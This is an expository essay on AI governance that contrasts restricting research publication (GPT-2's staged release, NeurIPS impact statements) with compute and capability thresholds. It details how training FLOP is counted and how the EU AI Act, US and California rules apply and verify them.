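# Compute and Capability Thresholds for AI Models as an Alternative to Restricting Research Papers

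## From restricting papers to regulating trained models

Laws can use compute thresholds or capability thresholds to identify AI models that need special care. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of calculation. A developer who uses more than that amount to train a model takes on legal duties, such as testing the model or reporting on it. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, and the duties begin when a model reaches it. The European Union and the United States have both set thresholds of this kind since 2023.

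Compute and capability thresholds mostly leave scientists free to publish what they like. An earlier debate about dangerous AI research, most active between 2019 and 2021, was about whether laboratories or conferences should sometimes hold results back. It ran into the scoping problem, the difficulty of writing a rule that covers the dangerous cases and leaves out the harmless ones. Most advances in machine learning are general methods that aren't tied to any particular danger. A threshold changes the trigger, the fact that brings a legal duty into force, from a property of a paper to a property of a trained model. This change may solve the scoping problem or may only move it elsewhere.

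### What training leaves behind

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make the model, and inference compute is the FLOP needed each time it is used. The finished weights are stored in a file. GPT-2, the model at the centre of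 the first dispute, had 1.5 billion weights, which took up about six gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Three attempts on publication

The American AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with about a page of plausible prose. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model alongside the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full model's weights, as well as the training data and code that would have let others rebuild the model quickly, because it feared fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. So even in the best-known case of restraint in AI publishing, the company published the paper.

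By May OpenAI had replaced its refusal to release the full GPT-2 model with a staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the stages as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four outside research groups. One group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training on selected texts could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Another, at Cornell University, ran what was in effect an informal capability test by asking people how credible they found the model's output. They rated the largest model 6.91 out of 10 and the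 next largest 6.72, and OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to release the largest.

The company found no strong evidence of misuse. That finding is only slightly reassuring, because there was no unstaged release to compare with, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that states and other well-funded groups are hard to observe. They also acknowledged that two master's students at Brown University had rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done, and that a student in Munich had rebuilt it but decided against publishing. Other groups had released larger models before the November stage. Staging delayed the full release by nine months, and nobody can say with much confidence how much the delay helped.

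The second attempt came from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which required every paper submitted in 2020 to discuss its broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in a year with more than 11,000 submissions. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove a problematic data set, conditions that had little to do with whether knowledge of the method was dangerous.

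In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. About one paper in ten effectively declined to give a statement, which the conference's guidance allowed for work so theoretical or general that its authors foresaw no particular application. About a quarter of papers in theory and in optimisation, which includes the study of training methods, took the exemption, against 2 percent in applied work. Most theorists did write something, so these figures should not be given too much weight. The wording of the exemption matters more, because it excused general methods on the grounds that their authors could not say what they would be used for, and methods with such open-ended uses can have effects anywhere. A year later, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist for authors.

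Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups, makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and how much computation it used, and should make discussing consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should look for harms early in a project and commend the people who find them. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences, and should separately let a mixed panel of experts consider whether a risky paper needs redaction, a staged release or restricted access to its code. Only this last recommendation comes close to letting anyone withhold research, and the white paper reserves such steps for rare cases.

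### Why none of them could become a rule on content

These measures were voluntary or internal to a profession. A law based on any of them would have had to define which papers it covered, and none of the three provides that definition.

Suppose a paper presents a change to how a model's weights are adjusted in training that gives the same accuracy with half the operations, and tests it on a standard collection of English text. Three groups adopt the method within the year. One gets a better translation system for the same money. Another designs proteins, most of them candidate drugs, though the same tool could propose a toxin. A third trains a model to find holes in software, which could help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them. An official who wanted to prevent the break-in would have found no sign of it in the paper. A rule against papers that discuss hacking would miss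 this one, while a rule against papers that make hacking easier would cover it along with every other improvement in training and much of the field's ordinary output. A rule between these two would be hard to word, because the harm depends on what other people later do with the method.

People who worked on publication norms knew this. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) considered screening projects at the outset, much as hospitals screen research on patients. They judged this difficult because so much AI research builds very general capabilities. A footnote in the Partnership on AI white paper uses almost the same example as the one above, a new version of gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting weights), and describes its possible consequences as "combinatorially many".

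Existing content rules support this. The current NeurIPS handbook for authors (2026) bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. A reviewer can identify that goal in a paper about warheads, but a paper on cheaper training has a different primary goal, so the rule doesn't cover it. The handbook also prohibits work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, "facilitates" would cover the cheaper training method and nearly everything else. In practice the organisers rely on judgment. Ethics reviewers advise the programme committee, and NeurIPS (2026), in its call for these reviewers, describes rejection as a rare response to gross violations.

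A binding rule on content is possible in principle. American policy treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, a policy known as "born secret", though the Partnership on AI, in its survey of other fields, notes doubts about whether it is constitutional. But bomb design has a clear enough boundary that an official can usually tell whether a document falls inside it, and machine learning has no such boundary.

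Researchers also disagreed about what counted as a hazard. In March 2019 some 20 of them met over dinner and acted as the review panel of an imaginary company with a breakthrough to publish. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the survey that followed in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*. One group wanted openness in almost every case, another thought that review before publication might be useful, and the rest preferred to share within trusted circles. The sample was small, as the write-up acknowledges, but two years later the Partnership on AI still found no consensus on what makes research risky. It suggested a system of risk levels like those for biological laboratories, and one of its draft criteria was whether a technique makes some activity vastly more scalable. Cheap training makes many activities more scalable, so a technique for it could meet this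 criterion whatever its use.

Enforcing restrictions on papers would have caused its own problems. The white paper warns editors against judging a paper by the risks its authors admit to, because authors would then learn to hide them. Legal penalties would presumably give them more reason to do so. One laboratory's refusal to publish also doesn't bind other laboratories, though Leibowicz and colleagues thought it might delay similar work elsewhere by a few months or years.

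### When publishing helps the attacker

Even someone who could recognise a risky paper would still have to judge whether publishing it does more harm than good, because defenders read papers too. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. A strong state laboratory may be above that zone and an idle vandal below it.

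The same two considerations apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will start working on a remedy after reading the paper, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These factors favour disclosing flaws in ordinary software, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the hole, and automatic updates carry it to users. Security researchers therefore support disclosure once the vendor has had some warning, and several teams that published language models after GPT-2 borrowed their arguments.

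Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI researchers were right to borrow disclosure norms from computer security. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are much harder to patch than code. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no vendor can fix with a software update. Software that detects machine-made speech or text helps somewhat, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it, and screening everyone's calls would be costly and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

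This argument is only about security, and the two authors say explicitly that it leaves out scientific progress, economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, any of which might outweigh the harm. They also set aside the most common defence of publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right as professional ethics, but it is much less persuasive for a single company with competitors. The framework also does not yield a legal rule, because its inputs (the skill of likely attackers, the price of a remedy) are facts about the world outside the paper. A panel of experts could estimate them case by case, but a statute could hardly list them in advance.

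One part of the analysis could be useful in drafting a statute. An AI publication may contain an idea, the code that implements it and the resulting weights, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these help different people. The idea matters most to able researchers who had nearly reached it themselves, while the code saves effort for less able ones. The weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training, and how much they matter depends on how much computation the training takes. When training is expensive, a laboratory can therefore publish its idea but withhold the weights, which are what an attacker with little money most lacks.

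### The model as a thing to control

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, generalizes the distinction between sharing knowledge and sharing a working tool. A biologist who publishes photographs of a new beetle shares knowledge about it, while an AI researcher who publishes a model so that colleagues can check the results also gives others a tool they can adapt and use. Scientists customarily treat the two acts alike, so they release models under rules made for knowledge, which gives the models what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity".

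Separating the trained model from the knowledge behind it gives a regulator something specific to regulate. Somebody made the model on particular machines and holds it in a particular place. Developers can also give partial access to a model. OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online service without giving them the weights. The Partnership on AI's guidance to authors lists a similar option, which is to communicate an insight without releasing the trained model that embodies it.

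The separation is imperfect. The Brown students worked from GPT-2's published method, so a paper can lead to a second trained model if the reader has the skill and the computers. Control of the original model also ends once its weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only as a hosted service. Its weights leaked 12 days later. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, which leaves little to control.

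Lawmakers did not turn to models after trying and failing to restrict papers, and they have seldom presented thresholds as a replacement for such restrictions. The literature on publication does not propose a legal threshold either, though a few works come close. In the post that announced GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI as a whole, and it asked governments to measure how the capabilities of such systems progress. It wanted the measurements to inform decisions about publication and policy, which links the two fairly directly, but it did not propose a duty that would apply at a particular score. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, as a check on who gets early access to a model. This would give an outside body oversight of the model itself, but the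 paper sets no threshold for which models would be covered.

The Partnership on AI wanted authors to report their computation partly because the figure indicates what others would need to train a similar model. It therefore already treated compute as a clue to risk, but only as information for readers. Shevlane identifies what to control but leaves open who should control it. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on what researchers disclose, and the two studies of NeurIPS on what a conference can ask of its authors. Thresholds and restrictions on papers have largely separate histories, and treating one as an alternative to the other is a comparison made afterwards. The comparison is still useful because both policies have to address the scoping problem.

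### Four tests for a trigger

Training compute and test scores are both proxies, things that are easier to measure than the risk of serious harm and that stand in for it. A proxy will err in both directions, and the choice between triggers is a choice about which errors to accept. Four tests bring the errors out:

1. Does the trigger catch the dangerous cases?
2. Does it spare the harmless ones?
3. Can an authority apply it before the harm happens?
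4. Can an outsider check it, without taking the developer's word?

The tests conflict with one another. Facts available early, such as the amount of computation a developer plans to use, are only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Its actual capabilities can't be measured until it exists, and the results depend on who runs the evaluation and how hard they try.

A trigger based on the content of papers does well on the fourth test, because anyone can read a published paper. It can do well on either of the first two tests only by failing the other, as the cheaper training method showed. It does poorly on the third. Prunkl and colleagues observe that research reaches a conference only once it is complete, and by then, as Shevlane notes, the researchers have often posted the paper online. A trained model poses different difficulties. Nobody can find a hazard by reading six gigabytes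 of numbers, but someone can count the operations that produced them, or give the model a task and see whether it succeeds.

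## How training compute is counted and why regulators chose it

Regulators compare a large model's training compute, such as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros), with a threshold. The European Union (EU) uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

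### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for this trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, or its error in predicting text, falls fairly regularly as training compute rises. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

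Compute is thus related to risk only through a series of correlations, and the later ones are weak. Larger models have sometimes done worse than smaller ones on particular tasks, and some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

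The stronger reasons for using compute are practical. A developer can calculate its training compute with little effort, and can estimate it before training starts because large runs are planned in advance. The number is also hard to game. With a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without losing much capability. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or design. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run, so a threshold at either level should spare students, most academic groups and small firms. This protection weakens over time, since the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

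Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and direct estimates of risk would be better proxies, but these are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. They conclude that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional the attached duties should be. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results of that examination should determine most of the safeguards. Similarly, American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives a very similar list of advantages and also treats the threshold as a filter, and neither work treats a low count as proof that a model is safe.

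The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more modest reasons for using compute. The Commission had to tell companies how to recognise a general-purpose model, and it judged that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible. It chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Restricting research papers presents a similar difficulty, because nobody could list the dangerous topics in advance.

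The compute threshold did not entirely remove the need to judge whether a model can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission explains that a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, while an exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose.

In setting the threshold, the Commission was also choosing whom to cover. The draft guidelines had put it at 10²², according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of its small reference models, which universities and non-profits had built purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above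 the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

### Chips and ideas

Another argument comes from work on compute governance, the branch of AI policy that acts through computing hardware. It is the closest this literature comes to a direct case for targeting compute rather than papers. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike data, algorithms and trained models.

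Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a developer who wants a model this year needs thousands of chips. Compute is excludable because a government can stop people from getting the chips, as the United States has tried to do by restricting exports to China. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, there is no record of who has read it, and it has no obvious unit of measurement.

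This argument is strong for controlling hardware but weaker for thresholds. A rule that attaches duties at 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't withhold chips, so it relies only on detecting and measuring compute. Detection is also imprecise. Ansari points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Published ideas can also partly substitute for chips, because a better method lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips.

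### Counting from the design and from the chips

A developer can count operations from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. Counting from the design takes two quantities: the number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens in the training text, D. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The training program then works backwards through the parameters to find how each should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Two operations plus four make six per parameter per token:

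training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Line | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10²⁴) | 405 billion parameters (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 63 times the line | 380 times the line |
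| 10²⁵ | 63% of the line | 3.8 times the line |
| 10²⁶ | 6.3% of the line | 38% of the line |

Both models are far above the European threshold for general-purpose models, but only the larger one is above the threshold for systemic risk. The smaller one would cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Of the European Commission's unnamed example models, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while another with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used eleven times as much text.

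The formula is a good approximation for ordinary models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues made a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. They included the extra work of processing long texts and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, a difference of about 6 percent. The formula applies as it stands to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Erben and colleagues count only those. A mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need about a tenth of the training compute of a dense model of the same size trained on the same text.

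Counting from the hardware takes the number of chips, N, the time they ran in seconds, L, their peak speed in operations per second, H, and their utilisation, U, which is the share of that peak they achieved on average:

training compute = N × L × H × U

Chips in a large training run never work at full speed, because they have to wait for data and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent of peak speed as the usual range for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would together perform about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 68 days. At 30 percent, they would need about 90 days. Someone who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation could estimate the total only to within a factor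 of three.

The same formula suggests that Heim and Koessler's cost estimates are low. At 40 percent utilisation, a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about 7 million H100-hours. At their assumed rent of $1.80 an hour, that costs about $13 million, compared with their estimate of $7 million. They describe that rent as optimistic. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. The hardware count covers everything the chips did, but it can't separate tasks that shared a chip. The design count can assign operations to particular stages of training, but outsiders can't check it without the model's design and the size of its data set, which companies guard more closely than their chip usage. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers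 report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission lets developers use either method or another one.

### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which operations count toward a model's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on selected examples. Many also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

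Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute. Many firms also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring each version would be burdensome. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute has weakened since 2024. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a pre-training count can miss much of what makes a model capable.

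The AI Act uses a broader measure, the cumulative amount of computation, which the European Commission interprets in its guidelines as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging existing sets of weights, it must count the compute used to train each set. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to changes in the weights, so the same model can have two totals.

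Developers may leave out compute used for safety tests and other diagnostic work, for failed experiments with synthetic data, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They may also leave out compute used to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to train the stronger model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. Operations after release don't count either. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute.

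The Commission also exempts compute that improves a model only through what people learned from that compute, and gives the example of exploratory research that produces a more efficient training technique. A laboratory could use 10²⁵ FLOP on such experiments and count none of it towards the model that uses the technique. The exemption draws the same distinction as Shevlane between knowledge and a working tool. It is probably unavoidable, since nobody could add up the computation behind every idea a developer has read about, but it means the total measures only the last step in making a capable model and omits the research that reduced the compute needed for that step.

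Each of these rules can move a model across the line. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training and another 3 × 10²⁴ on generating private training text. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the Union presumes systemic risk. If the text were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the 3 × 10²⁴, and the same model would fall below the line. The Commission exempts such text because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Read literally, the exemption would let a developer take a model out of scope by publishing a data set, though the Commission might well refuse to accept a release made for that purpose.

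Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate the text in both cases. They would count an operation only if it changes the final weights, or if it produces material that depends on the model's current state and so can't easily be reused to train another model. Generated text that any model could learn from meets neither condition. They also point out that a company can buy such text instead of generating it, but concede that the Act lists synthetic data generation as part of the total.

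The two approaches also differ in how they count compute for a model assembled from several existing ones. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, into a single mixture of experts, the total under the Commission's rule would be at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They admit that this could let a developer hide compute by combining many models of similar size, but say they have seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

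How much these choices matter depends on the training technique. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that left out the games would have reduced its counted compute more than 500-fold. By contrast, when the research institute AllenAI trained a 405-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers, this stage added only about one part in 80,000 to the original training compute. Self-play and similar methods are now spreading to language models, which makes the rules on generated material more important.

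Developers already have to interpret the guidelines in cases the Commission did not spell out. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training. During reinforcement learning, another 32 chips ran a language model that graded the answers. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train a grader but don't mention the compute used to run one. The developers counted those chips as a separate block, but a company closer to the compute threshold would have a reason to leave them out.

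Rules for modifying someone else's model raise a similar problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed amount instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a separate covered model.

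The Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent, and it expects developers to document their assumptions. This margin doesn't move either of the worked cases across the threshold. With an estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be as high as 8.2 × 10²⁴, and with an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵, it could be as low as 2.7 × 10²⁵. The margin matters more near the threshold, where a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

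### Who checks the figure

Developers count their own training operations, and regulators mostly have to trust them. Ansari found that regimes in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of confirming a reported figure or finding a training run that a developer had not reported. Heim and Koessler list the possibility of outside verification among the advantages of using compute, but regulators have not yet put it into practice.

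The European Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Erben and colleagues think developers can be confident of the number from about two weeks before training begins, when they commit the chips. A compute threshold can therefore let an authority act before any harm occurs, although a notice at that point contains little information about risk.

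Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules and demand their documents. The simplest check on a developer's reported compute is to compare a hardware count with a design count. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two as evidence of non-compliance. A tenfold margin is too coarse for many of the models, since understating the compute of Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of four would put it below the European line. A developer could also falsify both counts so that they agree. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, but they still rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

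Regulators could also ask cloud companies for the records of chip-hours and power use they already keep for billing. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe and that the Commission's authority to demand cloud records is unclear. A developer could also split its training between several providers, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

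Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators investigate any model that scores much better than its reported compute would predict. This would catch some false reports, but it would also flag honest developers who had found a more efficient method. It also depends on measuring capability, and regulators chose to count compute because capability was hard to measure. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers as well, who may be the most likely source of evidence about a training run that a company never reported.

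The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would then take another four years to come into wide enough use.

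## The laws that draw a line in training compute

Training compute determines which developers have legal duties in the European Union, California and South Korea, and for about fifteen months it did so under a federal order in the United States. In the European Union, crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, while in California the threshold is part of a fixed definition. The threshold in the federal order was meant to last only until officials had written something better.

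### The two European lines

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model without using a number. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The European Commission converted this into a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which it considers typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. By the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model of that size reaches the threshold only if it is trained on at least about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

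Besides the compute threshold, the criterion requires a model to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater degree than it can use any other kind of output. A chess program or a weather model doesn't meet the criterion even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. A music generator that sings lyrics meets it, because singing is a form of speech, so the Commission has to exclude it on the separate ground that it is too narrow, as it does a speech transcriber. The list of outputs is in effect a rough capability test that a developer can apply without running experiments.

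Above this line, the duties mainly concern documentation. According to the European Commission, the developer must keep a technical record of how it built and tested the model, give a version of that record to firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Some openly released models are exempt from some of these duties.

The higher line is in the European Union's AI Act itself. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The legal test is therefore capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. The Commission can add benchmarks as further evidence. Until it does, a developer that trains its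 own model has to notify the Commission only if the model crosses the compute line.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must also evaluate those models (including by having testers attack them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the machines that hold them. These duties last for the whole life of the model, which the European Commission interprets as beginning with the main pre-training run. Later versions from the same developer count as the same model, so a company can't escape the duties by renaming an update.

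### Contesting the presumption

Article 52 of the Act lets a developer argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model crosses the line but does not present systemic risk. The developer has to supply the evidence. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, its data and the tools it will use. The arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Filing them doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, who must notify it again if relevant facts change substantially.

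A developer can't avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing a risk that still exists. This seems right, since safeguards can fail and people who have a model's weights can often remove them.

The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and can show that it performs clearly worse than the leading models on a range of tests. The Commission has said that the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the compute line. The company has a reasonable case, which gets stronger as the leading models improve and the line stays where it is. A company with a model at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would find the same argument much harder to make.

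A relative standard fits this purpose awkwardly. A model that can give someone real help making a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor releases a stronger one. The definition in the Act compares models only with one another, though the Commission expects the required level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", which may leave it room to consider absolute danger.

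### Designation below the line

The Commission can also classify a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it finds that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users the model has.

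A designated developer's duties begin when the European Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment, but the Commission will expect reasons that have arisen since the designation. If a developer fails to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the compute line, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, and the developer may be fined.

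Designation corrects some of the errors of a fixed compute threshold, because the Commission can use it to cover a capable model that took little compute to train. But someone has to notice the model first, and the Commission then has to justify its decision, mostly with evidence from a finished model that may already be on sale.

### Modified models

The one-third rule for firms that modify someone else's model also uses compute, but as a proportion of the original model's training compute. The European Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of extra text takes more operations. A fixed threshold would have allowed much heavier changes to small models than to large ones.

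Many developers keep their training compute secret, so a firm often can't know how much went into the original model. If the firm can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. The substitute figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

The substitute can make a large difference, so one company's decision about what to disclose can determine another company's legal duties. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published that figure, another firm could use up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider. If the developer kept the figure secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would be nine times lower. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk line, secrecy would lower the limit about ninetyfold.

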